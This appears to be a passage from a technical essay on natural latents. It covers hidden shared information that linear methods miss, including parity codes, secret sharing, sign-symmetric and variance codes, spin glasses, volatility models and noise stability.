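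When we treat each of the three probes as a single variable, any one of them determines the copied bit, so that bit is perfectly redundant. However, it doesn't mediate between the probes, because the parity rule still leaves one bit of dependence among their readings once the copied bit is known.

One reply in the discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math* suggests that space and time define the units, with each unit a small local region. This rules out some odd groupings, such as one coin from each room, but it doesn't settle the scale, since coins and rooms are both local regions.

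### Parity and energy

A disagreement that began under Wentworth's online forum post *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* depended on this choice of unit. The post proposes looking for natural concepts among functions that tolerate missing inputs, since in practice some inputs are always missing. Most functions don't tolerate them. If a function of a million bits has its output for each input string chosen by coin toss, a person who knows all but 50 of the input bits has, on average, less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. Parity is more fragile, because one missing bit leaves its value at fifty-fifty, whereas a person missing one input to a random function still has, on average, half a bit of information about the output.

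The energy of a gas passes the test for a natural latent, and one commenter attributed this to a symmetry in the laws of physics, as with other conserved quantities. Another commenter offered as a counterexample a long row of fair coins in which each step turns over an even number of coins. The parity of the row never changes, like the energy of an isolated gas, but the commenter argued that it isn't a natural latent. Without the last coin, one knows nothing about the parity, and given the parity, the other coins reveal the last. Energy is a sum over so many particles that leaving one out hardly matters.

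The first commenter replied that parity plays the same role for the coins as energy does for the gas, because when the row is long and thoroughly scrambled, parity is what one can learn about the late state from the early one. The commenters ended the discussion without agreeing.

Each was right about a different set of units. The objection took single coins at one moment as the units, which is the third row of the table. The reply took the whole row at two different moments, which is the first. That reply does need the two moments to be far apart. Under the law in the counterexample, each coin in a long row turns over with a probability of about 1/3 per step, so its correlation with itself one step later is also about 1/3, and parity doesn't mediate between neighbouring moments. (Energy doesn't either, as the first commenter pointed out: over a short interval, a gas also keeps details of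 where its particles are.)

After t steps the correlation has shrunk to 3⁻ᵗ. For a row of 1,000 coins, after ten steps the two moments still share one full bit through parity, but only about two ten-millionths of a bit apart from it. The Telephone Theorem predicts this pattern, in which some information survives perfectly and the rest dies out. A linear method applied early enough would find the information that dies out, but it would never find the parity.

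Parity and energy are also more alike than the objection implies. The parity of a row is the last binary digit of its number of tails, so an exact total contains the parity and has all its defects. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this point with a die of unknown bias. Anyone who knows the exact frequencies of the faces and all the rolls except one can work out the missing roll, so the exact frequencies fail both conditions, even though they look like a good stand-in for the bias.

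Rounding a total makes it less sensitive to any single variable. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped a million times and the number of tails is rounded down to a multiple of 100. Without one of the flips, the rounded number is uncertain only about one time in a hundred, and the rounded number and the other flips together determine the missing flip equally rarely. Energy works as a summary at a single moment because its leading digits can be estimated from any large sample of particles. Parity has no leading digits, so it can't be estimated this way.

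### Secret sharing and the two-per-cent condition

For everyday concepts, neither version of redundancy seems right. A single atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so the strong version is too strict. A dog is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom, which makes the weak version too weak a requirement. In reply to a reader who raised this, Wentworth described the condition he would like: if most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog, then the distribution of the atoms given "dog" should take some simple form, at least approximately.

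Wentworth also explained why this condition doesn't work as stated. XOR tricks can spread information over many variables so that any 2% of them recover it, while any smaller set contains none of it. He added that the individual variables would need exponentially large entropy. Perhaps a reasonable limit on their size would make the condition work.

Cryptographers have studied such constructions since 1979 under the name *secret sharing*. A dealer splits a secret into shares so that large enough groups of shareholders can recover it and smaller groups learn nothing. *SoK* (2025) lists an XOR-based scheme among the standard ones. In that scheme the secret is the XOR of all the shares, so recovering it requires every shareholder. The shares can be single bits, as in each room of coins, where Λ is the secret and each shareholder holds one coin.

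Letting smaller groups recover the secret takes more work. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, gives a compact case with three shareholders, any two of whom suffice. Let s be the secret and y₁, y₂ and y₃ independent fair ±1 bits. The shares are

(y₁, y₂s), (y₂, y₃s), (y₃, y₁s)

Each share alone is a pair of independent fair bits, whatever the value of s. Any two shares contain both yᵢ and yᵢs for some i, and their product is s. The drawback is that each share is twice as long as the secret.

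*Replicated sharing* extends this to any threshold, and here Wentworth's proviso holds. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, any 20 of which should reveal the secret while any 19 reveal nothing. Replicated sharing splits the secret into pieces whose XOR is the secret, with one piece for every possible set of 19 variables, and gives each piece to the 981 variables outside its set. Any 19 variables lack the piece made for their set. Any 20 together hold every piece, because at least one of them is outside each set of 19. Each variable holds as many pieces as there are ways to choose 19 items from 999, about 7 × 10³⁹, by the formula in *Improved Trade-offs Between Amortization and Download Bandwidth for Linear HSS* (2024).

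Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme does the same job with ten bits per variable. When two shares are enough to recover the secret, the dealer draws a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at the secret value, and hands out points on the line. Two points fix the line and so the secret, but a single point can be joined by a line to every possible secret. For a threshold of 20, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree 19 instead of a line. The arithmetic uses a finite number system, so that all values are equally likely, and the system must have more elements than there are shares. For 1,000 variables, 1,024 elements are enough. Addition in that system is bitwise XOR, so each bit of the secret is still a parity of bits from the shares.

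Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski (2020), in *Threshold Secret Sharing Requires a Linear-Size Alphabet*, proved that Shamir's share size is the best possible up to a small constant, even for a one-bit secret. An earlier bound they cite requires at least 9.9 bits per variable in this example. The variables must therefore grow with the system, but only as the logarithm of its size, so a billion variables would need 30 bits each. Wentworth's proviso holds for replicated sharing but not in general.

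A stricter limit on the size of the variables helps only if secrecy and recovery have to be perfect. Another bound that Bogdanov and colleagues quote implies that if every variable is a single bit and no single variable gives anything away, guaranteed recovery takes more than half of the variables. That rules out an exact 2% scheme. However, in *Secret Sharing with Binary Shares*, Lin, Cheraghchi and colleagues (2018) showed that if a negligible leak and a negligible chance of failure are allowed, a large enough number of one-bit variables can share a secret so that any 1.9% of them reveal essentially nothing and any 2% recover it. Natural latents are approximate in practice anyway, so allowing these small errors gives up little. Limiting the size of the variables will therefore not give Wentworth the condition he wants. Dogs presumably don't work like Shamir's polynomials, but the reason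 must be some property of dogs other than the size of the variables.

Shamir's scheme also shows that a secret can be recoverable from the variables without mediating their dependence. In the example with 1,000 variables, let the secret be ten random bits. Given the secret, each variable still has ten bits of entropy, or 10,000 in all. But 19 variables and the secret determine the whole polynomial, so the joint entropy given the secret is only 190 bits. The remaining dependence is 9,810 bits, ten more than without conditioning on the secret.

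With larger units, such as two separate blocks of 20 variables each, the scheme does have an exact natural latent, which is the entire polynomial rather than the secret. Either block determines the polynomial and therefore the other block, so the two share 200 bits. Yet any 20 of the 40 variables are mutually independent. Any two variables are therefore independent, so every covariance between the blocks is zero, even after each variable is transformed separately.

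## Sign-symmetric codes: the latent picks a direction and chance picks the sign

If we plot the two coins in a room as a point in the plane, with heads as +1 and tails as −1, a matching pair lands on (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which lie on one diagonal through the origin. A differing pair lands on (1, −1) or (−1, 1), on the other diagonal. The latent therefore determines the line, and an independent coin toss in each room determines which end of it the point lands on. The variables don't have to be bits, so this description also covers many continuous systems.

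### The random-direction model

Let v(Λ) be a list of numbers, one for each variable in block A, that depends on the latent, and let w(Λ) be a similar list for B. In the *random-direction model*,

A = s v(Λ) + noise

B = t w(Λ) + noise

The signs s and t are fair ±1 coin tosses, independent of each other and of Λ. The noise has mean zero and is independent of everything else. A therefore has mean zero for every value of Λ, so the cross-covariance matrix C is zero by the conditional-mean lemma.

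The sign drops out of any product of two variables in a block, because s² = 1. The conditional second moments are therefore

E[AAᵀ|Λ] = v(Λ)v(Λ)ᵀ + N

Here N is the covariance matrix of the noise, and the entry of vvᵀ in row i and column j is vᵢvⱼ. This matrix determines v up to its overall sign, so two latent values that pick different lines always have different second moments. Applied to products, the lemma gives

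Cov(AᵢAⱼ, BₖBₗ) = Cov(vᵢvⱼ, wₖwₗ)

Unless these covariances happen to cancel, the degree of dependence is two in each block. (If Λ changes only the length of v and not its line, the result is a variance code.)

A *sign-symmetric code* is any encoding in which a block and its negative are equally likely for every value of the latent. Negating a block changes the sign of every product of an odd number of its variables, so all such products average zero given Λ, and the degree of dependence must be even. *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime* (Pumir, Singer and Boumal, 2019) uses the same argument for clouds of points seen after random rotations and reflections. For points on a line, the only such transformation is a change of sign, and the problem becomes the random-direction model with a single v.

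### Two directions and two coins

In the simplest example, A is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when Λ = 1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when Λ = −1. Calling the two variables x₁ and x₂, and leaving out the noise,

x₁² − x₂² = Λ

If B follows the same rule with its own sign, x₁² is the same in both blocks, so its correlation between them is 1, but x₁ is uncorrelated with everything in the other block.

Now replace the two variables with y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, which rotates the picture by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. The four points become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and

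y₁y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂² = Λ

These are the two coins, and Λ is their parity. Two-bit parity and the two-direction code are the same structure in different coordinates. The change of coordinates is linear, so CCA returns zero for both.

The two lines don't have to meet at right angles. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) builds its data from two basis vectors that may differ in length, with the XOR of their signs as the label. When the lengths differ, the lines are no longer perpendicular, but every linear predictor still fails.

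Researchers often use this structure to test what neural networks can learn beyond linear rules. The label is then the second block, like the lamp in the earlier example. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) placed these four points in the first two of d variables and filled the others with random bits. Four units that compute the positive parts of x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ are enough to compute the label, since |x₁| − |x₂| = Λ. They proved that the best network under a small penalty on large weights needs a number of examples proportional to d. The neural tangent kernel, a method with a fixed set of nonlinear features, needs about d² because its features can't adapt to the two variables that matter.

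In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise around the four points and gave some training examples the wrong label. After one training step, their network was approximately a linear classifier. It fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones, because there were far more variables than observations, but its accuracy on new examples was about 50%. With further training, its neurons lined up with the two directions and accuracy on new examples approached 100%.

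### Three coins break the symmetry

Turn over all three coins in a three-coin parity and their product changes sign. A block and its negative now stand for opposite values of Λ, so the code is no longer sign-symmetric. The combinations with product +1 are

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1), (−1, −1, 1)

The four sign combinations with product +1 are corners of a cube that form a tetrahedron, and the four with product −1 form the opposite tetrahedron. As in any parity code, each sign and each product of two signs averages zero for either value of Λ. The second-moment matrix is the identity for both tetrahedra, so a method that compares second moments cannot distinguish them.

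With four coins, the code is sign-symmetric again, because reversing all four signs leaves the product unchanged. But each value of Λ now allows four lines instead of one, and averaging vvᵀ over the four gives the identity for both values. Sign symmetry therefore rules out odd degrees but doesn't guarantee that degree two is enough.

### Random phase and random position

Other random transformations can hide a latent in the same way. Let A = g v(Λ), where g is a random transformation chosen separately for each block. The mean of A given Λ is E[g] v(Λ), which is constant whenever averaging over g removes the differences between the patterns v(Λ).

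Suppose two singers in separate rooms hold the same note but start at independent times. The air pressure in each room at time τ is cos(ωτ + φ), where the note sets the frequency ω and the phase φ is uniformly random. For any note, the pressure at each instant averages zero over φ, so no instant in one recording correlates with any instant in the other. Within a recording, however, the product of the pressures at two instants h apart averages ½cos(ωh), which depends on the note.

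A random position can hide information from correlation just as a random sign can. Suppose one material has coarse stripes, with pixels repeating 1, 1, −1, −1, and another has fine stripes, repeating 1, −1, 1, −1. If we take four neighbouring pixels from a random starting point, each pixel is equally likely to be light or dark in both materials. But the first and third pixels always differ in the coarse material and always match in the fine one, so their product identifies the material. Two patches of the same material with independent random starting points therefore share full information about which material they come from, even though no pixel in one is correlated with any pixel in the other.

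The independence of the starting points is essential. On a perfectly regular wallpaper, one patch fixes the position of the pattern everywhere, so pixels stay correlated at any distance. In gravel or bark, irregularities accumulate until the grains in one patch say nothing about where the grains lie in a distant one. The material is still the same, which fits the Telephone Theorem's account of what survives over a distance. (Measurements on real textures come later.)

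Mathematicians call the study of patterns at random positions *multi-reference alignment*. They usually put the pattern on a ring and split it into Fourier components, which are waves of different lengths. *Projected multi-reference alignment* (2026) shows that averaging over all positions removes every component except the overall mean. So if two materials differ in mean brightness, every pixel in one patch has the same covariance with every pixel in the other, and C has rank one. Otherwise, C is zero. A linear method can therefore find at most one shared dimension, however rich the pattern.

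Second moments give the power spectrum, which is the strength of each wave. Third moments give the *bispectrum*, which also depends on how the waves line up, as the formulas in *Distribution-Free Symmetry Detection in Multi-Reference Alignment at Low SNR* (2026) show. A pattern and its mirror image have the same power spectrum, so telling them apart requires a third moment. Suppose three pixels on a ring have brightness 0, 1 and 3 in one material, and 3, 1 and 0 in the other. Both materials have the same mean brightness, mean square and average product of neighbours. But the squared brightness of a pixel times the brightness of its right-hand neighbour averages 1 in the first material and 3 in the second.

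*Bispectrum Inversion with Application to Multireference Alignment* (2017) notes that the power spectrum almost never determines a one-dimensional pattern uniquely. But recognising a material is easier than reconstructing its pattern, and requires only that the candidate materials have different spectra.

### Hidden order in liquid crystals and magnets

Sign symmetry occurs in nematic liquid crystals, whose rod-like molecules tend to line up along a common axis. As *The Q-tensor Model with Uniaxial Constraint* (2020) explains, a molecule is as likely to point one way along the axis as the other, so the average direction is zero and the first useful information is in the second moments. The usual measure of order is the second-moment matrix minus a third of the identity. *Equilibrium order parameters of liquid crystals in the Landau-De Gennes theory* (2008) gives its eigenvalues for perfect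 alignment as 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. All three are zero when the molecules point equally in all directions.

*Spin glasses* fit this pattern less neatly. They are magnetic materials, such as copper with a little manganese, in which some pairs of atoms have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. The simplest models describe each atom by a spin of +1 or −1. Below a critical temperature, the spins stay close to fixed directions that look random (Dahlberg, González-Adalid Pemartín and colleagues, 2024, *Spin-glass dynamics*). The overall magnetization is zero, but the average of the squared local magnetization is not. Sam Edwards and Phil Anderson introduced this average as a measure of order in 1975 (Sherrington and Kirkpatrick, 2025, *50 years of spin glass theory*).

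Correlations between spins need the same treatment. Bouchaud and Biroli, in *Non linear susceptibility in glassy systems*, point out that strongly correlated and strongly anticorrelated pairs cancel in the average, and that squaring each correlation first prevents this. Write ⟨ ⟩ for the average over time in one sample and [ ] for the average over samples. For two distant spins Sᵢ and Sⱼ,

[⟨SᵢSⱼ⟩] ≈ 0, but [⟨SᵢSⱼ⟩²] > 0

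In the *Mattis model*, each sample has a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, and the spins settle near the pattern or its exact reverse. In the version used in *How Path Integral Diffusion Decides a Finite Spin Glass* (2026), the magnetization along the pattern is about 0.8. In a large sample, two spins then have a correlation of about 0.64 or −0.64, depending on whether the pattern has the same sign or opposite signs at their sites. Over many random patterns, the correlation averages zero and its square averages 0.41.

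The correlations are zero only when different samples are pooled. Within a single sample, observed for long enough, they would be ±0.64 everywhere, and a linear method would find the pattern easily. Pooling hides the pattern in the same way in any data set that mixes many objects, each with its own arrangement of signs.

With only one snapshot per sample, any two spins are independent in the pooled data. Two independent snapshots of each sample are enough to reveal the dependence. Let a₁ and a₂ be one spin in the first and second snapshots, and b₁ and b₂ a distant spin in the same two snapshots. If every spin follows the pattern exactly, then a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ are both +1 when the snapshots have the same overall sign, and both −1 when they have opposite signs. Everything else about the four values is random, so they have exactly the distribution of the four coins in the two rooms. *Spatial correlation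 functions in 3-d Ising spin glasses* (De Dominicis, Giardina and colleagues) expresses the average squared correlation as the average of the product a₁a₂b₁b₂. In the Mattis example, imperfect alignment reduces this average from 1 to 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

### A reference that fixes the sign

We can restore ordinary correlation between the two rooms by turning over both coins in a pair whenever the first shows tails. The second coin then shows the product of the original pair, so the second coins in the two rooms have a correlation of 1.

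For the random-direction model, the equivalent step is to multiply each block by its own sign:

Cov(sA, tB) = Cov(v(Λ), w(Λ))

The sign can come from a variable within the block or from a neighbouring reference block. Just adding the reference to the list of variables doesn't help, because s has no covariance with B either.

In a spin glass, a second snapshot can serve as the reference. Dahlberg and colleagues show maps of two simulated copies of one spin glass in which the average magnetization is zero throughout. Multiplying the copies together site by site reveals a clear pattern. Nishimori (2026), in *Physical interpretation of spin-glass models with correlated disorder*, describes this step as redefining "up" at each site. Every spin in the reference then points up, and the magnetization of any other snapshot equals its average site-by-site product with the reference. This turns the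 Mattis model, which Nishimori calls "a ferromagnet in disguise", into an ordinary magnet. In a true spin glass, the same step reveals the order but leaves the interactions in conflict, since no choice of "up" can satisfy them all.

A biased sign does part of a reference's work. If s and t are each +1 with probability p, the conditional means are (2p − 1) times v and w, and

C = (2p − 1)² Cov(v(Λ), w(Λ))

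At p = 0.6, the two-direction example has a canonical correlation of 0.04, which takes thousands of observations to distinguish reliably from zero. An uneven distribution of positions also helps with the alignment problem. *Mathematics for cryo-electron microscopy* (2018) reports that the first two moments are enough to reconstruct a pattern if some positions are more likely than others, unless the distribution is periodic.

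Noise limits how well a block can supply its own reference. Pumir and colleagues proved that with enough noise, any guess at the sign of a single observation is wrong nearly half the time, even if the direction v is known. Averaging products over many observations still recovers v up to its sign, but it takes more observations than if the signs were known. With N observations and noise of standard deviation σ, the mean squared error is proportional to σ²/N if the signs are known and to σ⁴/N if they are unknown and the noise is large. When the noise is ten times the scale of the signal, losing the signs multiplies the number of observations needed by about a hundred. For estimates based on products of d variables, *Degree bounds for fields of rational invariants* (2023) traces a factor of σ²ᵈ to the variance of the estimator. At the same noise level, patterns that differ only in their third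 moments, such as the mirror images, would therefore require about 10,000 times as many observations as patterns in known positions.

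## Variance codes: the latent sets the spread

In a gas at equilibrium, each component of a molecule's velocity follows a bell curve centred on zero, since the molecule is as likely to move left as right. Heating the gas widens the curve without moving its centre. Two distant chunks of the gas have the same temperature, but temperature changes only the spread of the velocities, and the velocities in one chunk therefore have zero covariance with those in the other. Temperature is close to a natural latent, but a linear method applied to the velocities cannot find it.

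In a *variance code*, the latent sets the spread of the variables without changing their mean. It determines how far from the origin the block tends to lie, whereas in the random-direction model it determines a line through the origin.

### Two spreads

Let Λ set a variance σ² to 1 or 4 with equal probability. Given Λ, every variable in both blocks is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². For the gas, this corresponds to a fourfold change in absolute temperature, for example from 150 to 600 kelvin. The conditional means are zero in both states, so the cross-covariance matrix C is zero by the conditional-mean lemma.

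The lemma also applies to squares. The average of Aᵢ² given Λ is σ², so

Cov(Aᵢ², Bⱼ²) = Var(σ²) = 2.25

because 1 and 4 each lie 1.5 away from their mean of 2.5. The fourth power of a bell-curve variable averages 3σ⁴, and σ⁴ averages 8.5 over the two states, so the variance of a single square is 3 × 8.5 − 2.5² = 19.25. The correlation between two squares is therefore 2.25/19.25, or about 0.12.

That is weak because one draw says little about the spread it came from. Averaging the squares of all n variables in a block, which gives the block's average *energy*, helps a great deal. Each square fluctuates around σ² with variance 2σ⁴, which averages 17, and averaging n of them divides this by n:

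Corr(average square of A, average square of B) = 2.25 / (2.25 + 17/n)

The squaring has to come before the adding. A weighted sum of the variables, with weights of length one, is just another bell-curve variable with variance σ². Its square has a correlation of 0.12 with the square of any such sum from the other block, however many variables it combines. (This weakens methods that compare blocks through one-dimensional projections, which come up later.)

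The best rule for reading Λ from one block is to guess "wide" when the average square exceeds about 1.85, where the data are equally likely under both states. If p and q are the block's probability densities in the two states, the chance of a wrong guess is half the integral of the smaller of p and q, which is at most half the integral of √(pq). Because the variables are independent within each state, the integral of √(pq) is a product with one factor per variable. Each factor is √(2×1×2/(1+4)), or about 0.894, so the chance of error is at most half of 0.894ⁿ.

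| Variables per block | Correlation of average squares | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 45% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 16% | 7% |
| 25 | 0.77 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.0007% | below 0.0001% |

At n = 50, the correlation between the two blocks' average squares is only 0.87 because the averages still fluctuate within each state, even though either block is almost always enough to identify Λ. If we record only whether each average is above or below 1.85, the two records agree more than 99.9% of the time. One block of 50 leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the mediation error is exactly zero. The latent becomes perfectly shared as the blocks grow.

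### Losing half a block

Each variable in a variance code carries a little evidence about the latent, so a guess from a single variable is right 66% of the time. With 50 variables the error is 0.03%, and losing any half of them raises it to 0.8%. With a parity, losing a single coin reduces the guess to fifty-fifty.

The choice of units also matters less for the variance code than for parity, which mediates between rooms but not between single coins. In the variance code, single variables are independent given Λ, so mediation is exact at every scale. Only redundancy requires large units. The usual solution is to group many variables into two or three chunks, as *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* does with rolls of a biased die, and this works for a spread too.

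For the gas, 17 molecules have 51 velocity components, enough to tell 150 kelvin from 600 almost without error. Finer distinctions take more molecules, because a variance estimated from n components has a typical relative error of √(2/n). A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to estimate its temperature with a typical error of about 0.05 kelvin. Wentworth and Lorell give average energy as the summary of an isolated gas, and kinetic energy is proportional to squared velocity. The mean of each molecule's energy therefore depends on the latent, so recording energies instead of velocities lets ordinary covariance detect the shared information.

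### When the shape changes

A latent can also change which variables vary together. Suppose each block has two variables, each with mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation within the block is 0.8 in one state and −0.8 in the other. Neither variable alone carries any information about the state, and squares from different blocks are uncorrelated. But the product of block A's variables, A₁A₂, averages 0.8 in the first state and −0.8 in the second, and its correlation with block B's product, B₁B₂, is 0.28.

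Rotating each block by 45 degrees turns the change in correlation into a change in spread. The sum and difference of the two variables, divided by √2, have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 in one state and 0.2 and 1.8 in the other. The average total energy is the same in both states, so a method that measures only total energy would miss the latent. If the correlations were 1 and −1, every point would lie on one of two diagonals, as in the random-direction model.

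In general, let the covariance matrix within A be Σ(Λ) and that within B be T(Λ), with all means zero. Then

Cov(AᵢAⱼ, BₖBₗ) = Cov(Σᵢⱼ(Λ), Tₖₗ(Λ))

A block of 50 variables has 1,275 squares and pairwise products, so a computer can easily check them all. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) applies this kind of model to photographs. In its model, the local covariance varies smoothly across the image, and most of the local variation tends to lie along a few directions.

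### A continuous scale

Nothing requires the spread to take only two values. A *Gaussian scale mixture* multiplies a list U of jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero by a random positive scale:

X = √z U

Here z is independent of U and the same for the whole list. Strela, Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) point out in *Image Denoising Using a Local Gaussian Scale Mixture Model* that if the variables in U are uncorrelated, so are those in X. In that case, their best estimate of z is the average energy of the block, up to a constant. If the variables in U are correlated, the estimate removes those correlations before squaring.

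*Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images* (Wainwright and Simoncelli, 1999) proposed the model for photographs, where the outputs of neighbouring filters are nearly uncorrelated but tend to be large in magnitude together. Mixing narrow and wide bell curves produces more extreme values than a single bell curve with the same variance. In the two-spread example, the average fourth power is 4.08 times the squared variance, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. But heavy tails in each variable don't prove that two blocks share a scale, because each variable would have the same histogram if the blocks' scales were independent.

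Many familiar heavy-tailed distributions are scale mixtures, including Student's t and the Laplace distribution. Wainwright, Simoncelli and Willsky (2001), in *Random Cascades on Wavelet Trees*, give the exact criterion, due to Andrews and Mallows. A variable is a scale mixture exactly when its density is symmetric about zero and, as a function of squared distance from zero, has successive derivatives that alternate in sign, starting with a negative first derivative. Coins are not scale mixtures, since they never take extreme values.

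Two blocks never share a continuous scale perfectly. However large the blocks, B adds about half a bit of information about z beyond what A provides, because adding B doubles the number of variables, which narrows the estimate by a factor of √2, and log₂√2 is ½. Gaussian pairs whose correlation approaches 1 have the same half-bit redundancy error. In both cases, the error matters less as the shared information grows. Here, the shared information grows by about half a bit each time both blocks double in size.

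### Spread that depends on the past

Statisticians call unequal spread *heteroscedasticity*, from the Greek for "different scatter". A series of daily price changes is heteroscedastic if it has calm stretches and wild ones, even if its average change is always zero. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, introduced a class of models for such series, known as ARCH. In the simplest,

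yₜ = eₜ √(α₀ + α₁yₜ₋₁²)

where eₜ is fresh noise from a standard bell curve. A large move in either direction yesterday widens today's range of likely moves but doesn't help predict today's direction. The series is uncorrelated from day to day, while its squares are correlated.

Yang and Pan tried their canonical-correlation test on this form of dependence. The variables in their first block are independent standard Gaussians, and each sets the variance of a partner in the second block by the formula above. Their statistic could not detect the dependence until they squared every variable. With blocks of 50 and 100 variables observed 200 times, the squared version detected it in 62% of simulated data sets at α₁ = 0.1, where partners' squares have a true correlation of about 0.10. At α₁ = 0.3, where that correlation is about 0.27, it detected the dependence in every data set.

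In another simulation, the test worked without squaring, even though the covariances were zero. Each of the first variables in the second block was the fourth power of a partner in the first block, minus its mean, and the test detected the link in 81% to 86% of data sets. It could do so because estimated covariances scatter around zero by an amount that depends on the average of Aᵢ²Bⱼ². That average is 8.5 in the two-spread model and 6.25 for unrelated blocks, so the model's estimated covariances are typically about 17% larger in magnitude than for unrelated blocks. They still shrink to zero as observations accumulate, and detecting the excess amounts to using fourth moments. In the ARCH simulation, the excess is smaller and affects only partners, so the other pairs mask it.

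An ARCH model has no separate latent, since past observations determine the current variance exactly. *Stochastic variance models* do have one. Harvey, Ruiz and Shephard (1994), in *Multivariate Stochastic Variance Models*, let the logarithm of the variance, hₜ, follow its own random course:

yₜ = eₜ exp(hₜ/2)

Two distant stretches of time have related spreads only if the spread changes slowly. If each day's hₜ keeps a fraction φ of the previous day's deviation from the average, values of hₜ that are d days apart have correlation φᵈ. At φ = 0.99, the correlation is 0.37 after 100 days, while at φ = 0.5 it falls below 0.001 after ten.

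### Taking logarithms

Squaring the last equation and taking logarithms gives

log yₜ² = hₜ + log eₜ²

The latent is now an added term, as in a linear network. The noise term has a mean of −1.27 and a variance of π²/2, or 4.93, whatever the value of hₜ. *Recursive variational Gaussian approximation with the Whittle likelihood* (2024) derives these values from the gamma distribution of a squared standard Gaussian variable.

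Harvey and colleagues extend the model to many series whose log-variances are weighted sums of a few common factors. If two blocks of such series have independent noise, the cross-covariance matrix of their log squared values has rank at most the number of factors. An SVD of this matrix can then show the number of shared dimensions of spread, as it did for Wentworth's summaries.

The noise is far from Gaussian, because a value close to zero has a large negative logarithm. Harvey and colleagues still treat it as Gaussian when they estimate the model, and cite simulations in which this works well for the sample sizes usual in finance. *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Factor Multivariate Stochastic Volatility Models* (2010) calls the approximation unreliable and replaces it with a mixture of five Gaussians. The shape of the noise matters less for detecting a link, since covariance doesn't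 require Gaussian variables. It matters more for estimating the latent, because the best estimate is no longer a weighted sum of the log squares.

Logarithms work better on whole blocks than on single variables. In the two-spread model, the correlation between two single variables is 0.09 for log squares, 0.12 for squares and 0.15 for absolute values. With 50 variables per block, the correlation between blocks is 0.83 for the average log square, 0.87 for the average square and 0.92 for the logarithm of the average square. Averaging before taking the logarithm removes the values near zero, and the logarithm then makes the remaining fluctuations equally large in both states.

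All these transforms discard signs. Harvey and colleagues recover the sign of the correlation between the noise in two series by counting how often paired values in the original data have the same sign.

### When the mean moves too

A latent that changes the spread often shifts the mean as well, and a linear method then detects part of the signal. Suppose the wide state of the two-spread model also raises the mean of every variable by 0.5. Each variable in A then has a covariance of 0.0625 with each variable in B, which is a correlation of about 0.02. CCA combines these weak correlations across the 50 variables in each block and returns a single canonical correlation of 0.56.

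This result reveals the link but greatly understates its strength. Guessing Λ from the plain average of a block is wrong about 11% of the time, while a guess based on squares is wrong less than 0.04% of the time. Putting 0.56 into the Gaussian formula for mutual information gives 0.27 bits, but the blocks share more than 0.99 bits.

Harvey and colleagues discuss a model by Diebold and Nerlove in which one hidden factor with a changing spread drives several series. The factor moves both the levels and the volatility of the series, and Harvey and colleagues argue that for many purposes these two effects need separate treatment. If separate latents control the mean and the spread, a linear method may recover the first completely and miss the second. Engle's test for ARCH effects addresses this by fitting a linear regression and then checking whether the squared residuals are correlated over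 time.

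## Why noise erases parity codes and spares variance codes

Suppose someone knocks the tables in both rooms before the visitor arrives, and each coin has a 1% chance of turning over. With two coins per room, a visitor who reads "same" or "different" from one room is still right 98% of the time. With a hundred coins per room and the product of all hundred as the latent, the visitor is right only 57% of the time. The same noise has almost no effect on a variance code with a hundred variables per block.

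### Noise stability

Let each ±1 bit flip independently with probability ε. The noisy version of bit xᵢ is then xᵢnᵢ, where nᵢ is −1 with probability ε and +1 otherwise. The average of nᵢ is 1 − 2ε, or ρ for short. The *noise stability* of a function f is the average product of its clean and noisy values:

Stab(f) = E[f(x) f(y)]

Here x is a string of independent fair bits and y is its noisy copy. If f is +1 and −1 equally often, its noise stability is the correlation between the two values. For a parity of k bits, each xᵢ appears twice and cancels, which leaves only the noise:

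E[n₁n₂…nₖ] = (1−2ε)ᵏ

When both blocks are noisy, any of 2k bits can flip, so the correlation between the two parities is (1−2ε)²ᵏ. The parities carry all the dependence between the blocks, so this number also determines the mutual information. At ε = 0.01 the figures are:

| Shared latent | Correlation of clean and noisy value | Correlation between two noisy blocks | Information still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
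| A single bit | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 bits |
| Parity of 2 bits | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.76 bits |
| Parity of 10 bits | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.35 bits |
| Parity of 100 bits | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.0002 bits |
| Majority of 100 bits | 0.87 | 0.76 | at least 0.47 bits |

The majority figure comes from a formula that *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives for long strings. The sum of the clean bits and the sum of the noisy bits are nearly jointly Gaussian, with correlation ρ. The sums have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the stability of a majority vote is 1 − (2/π) arccos ρ.

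Other functions fall between these cases. With a function written as a weighted sum of products of distinct bits, let Wₖ be the total squared weight on products of k bits. For a function with values ±1 these totals add up to one, and noise shrinks each of them by its own factor:

Stab(f) = W₀ + ρW₁ + ρ²W₂ + ρ³W₃ + …

If a function's output still has a correlation of 0.9 with its original value after 1% of the input bits flip, the function can therefore have at most 12% of its weight on products of 100 bits or more. A majority vote has about 64% of its weight on single bits, and its correlation with the sum of the bits is 0.80.

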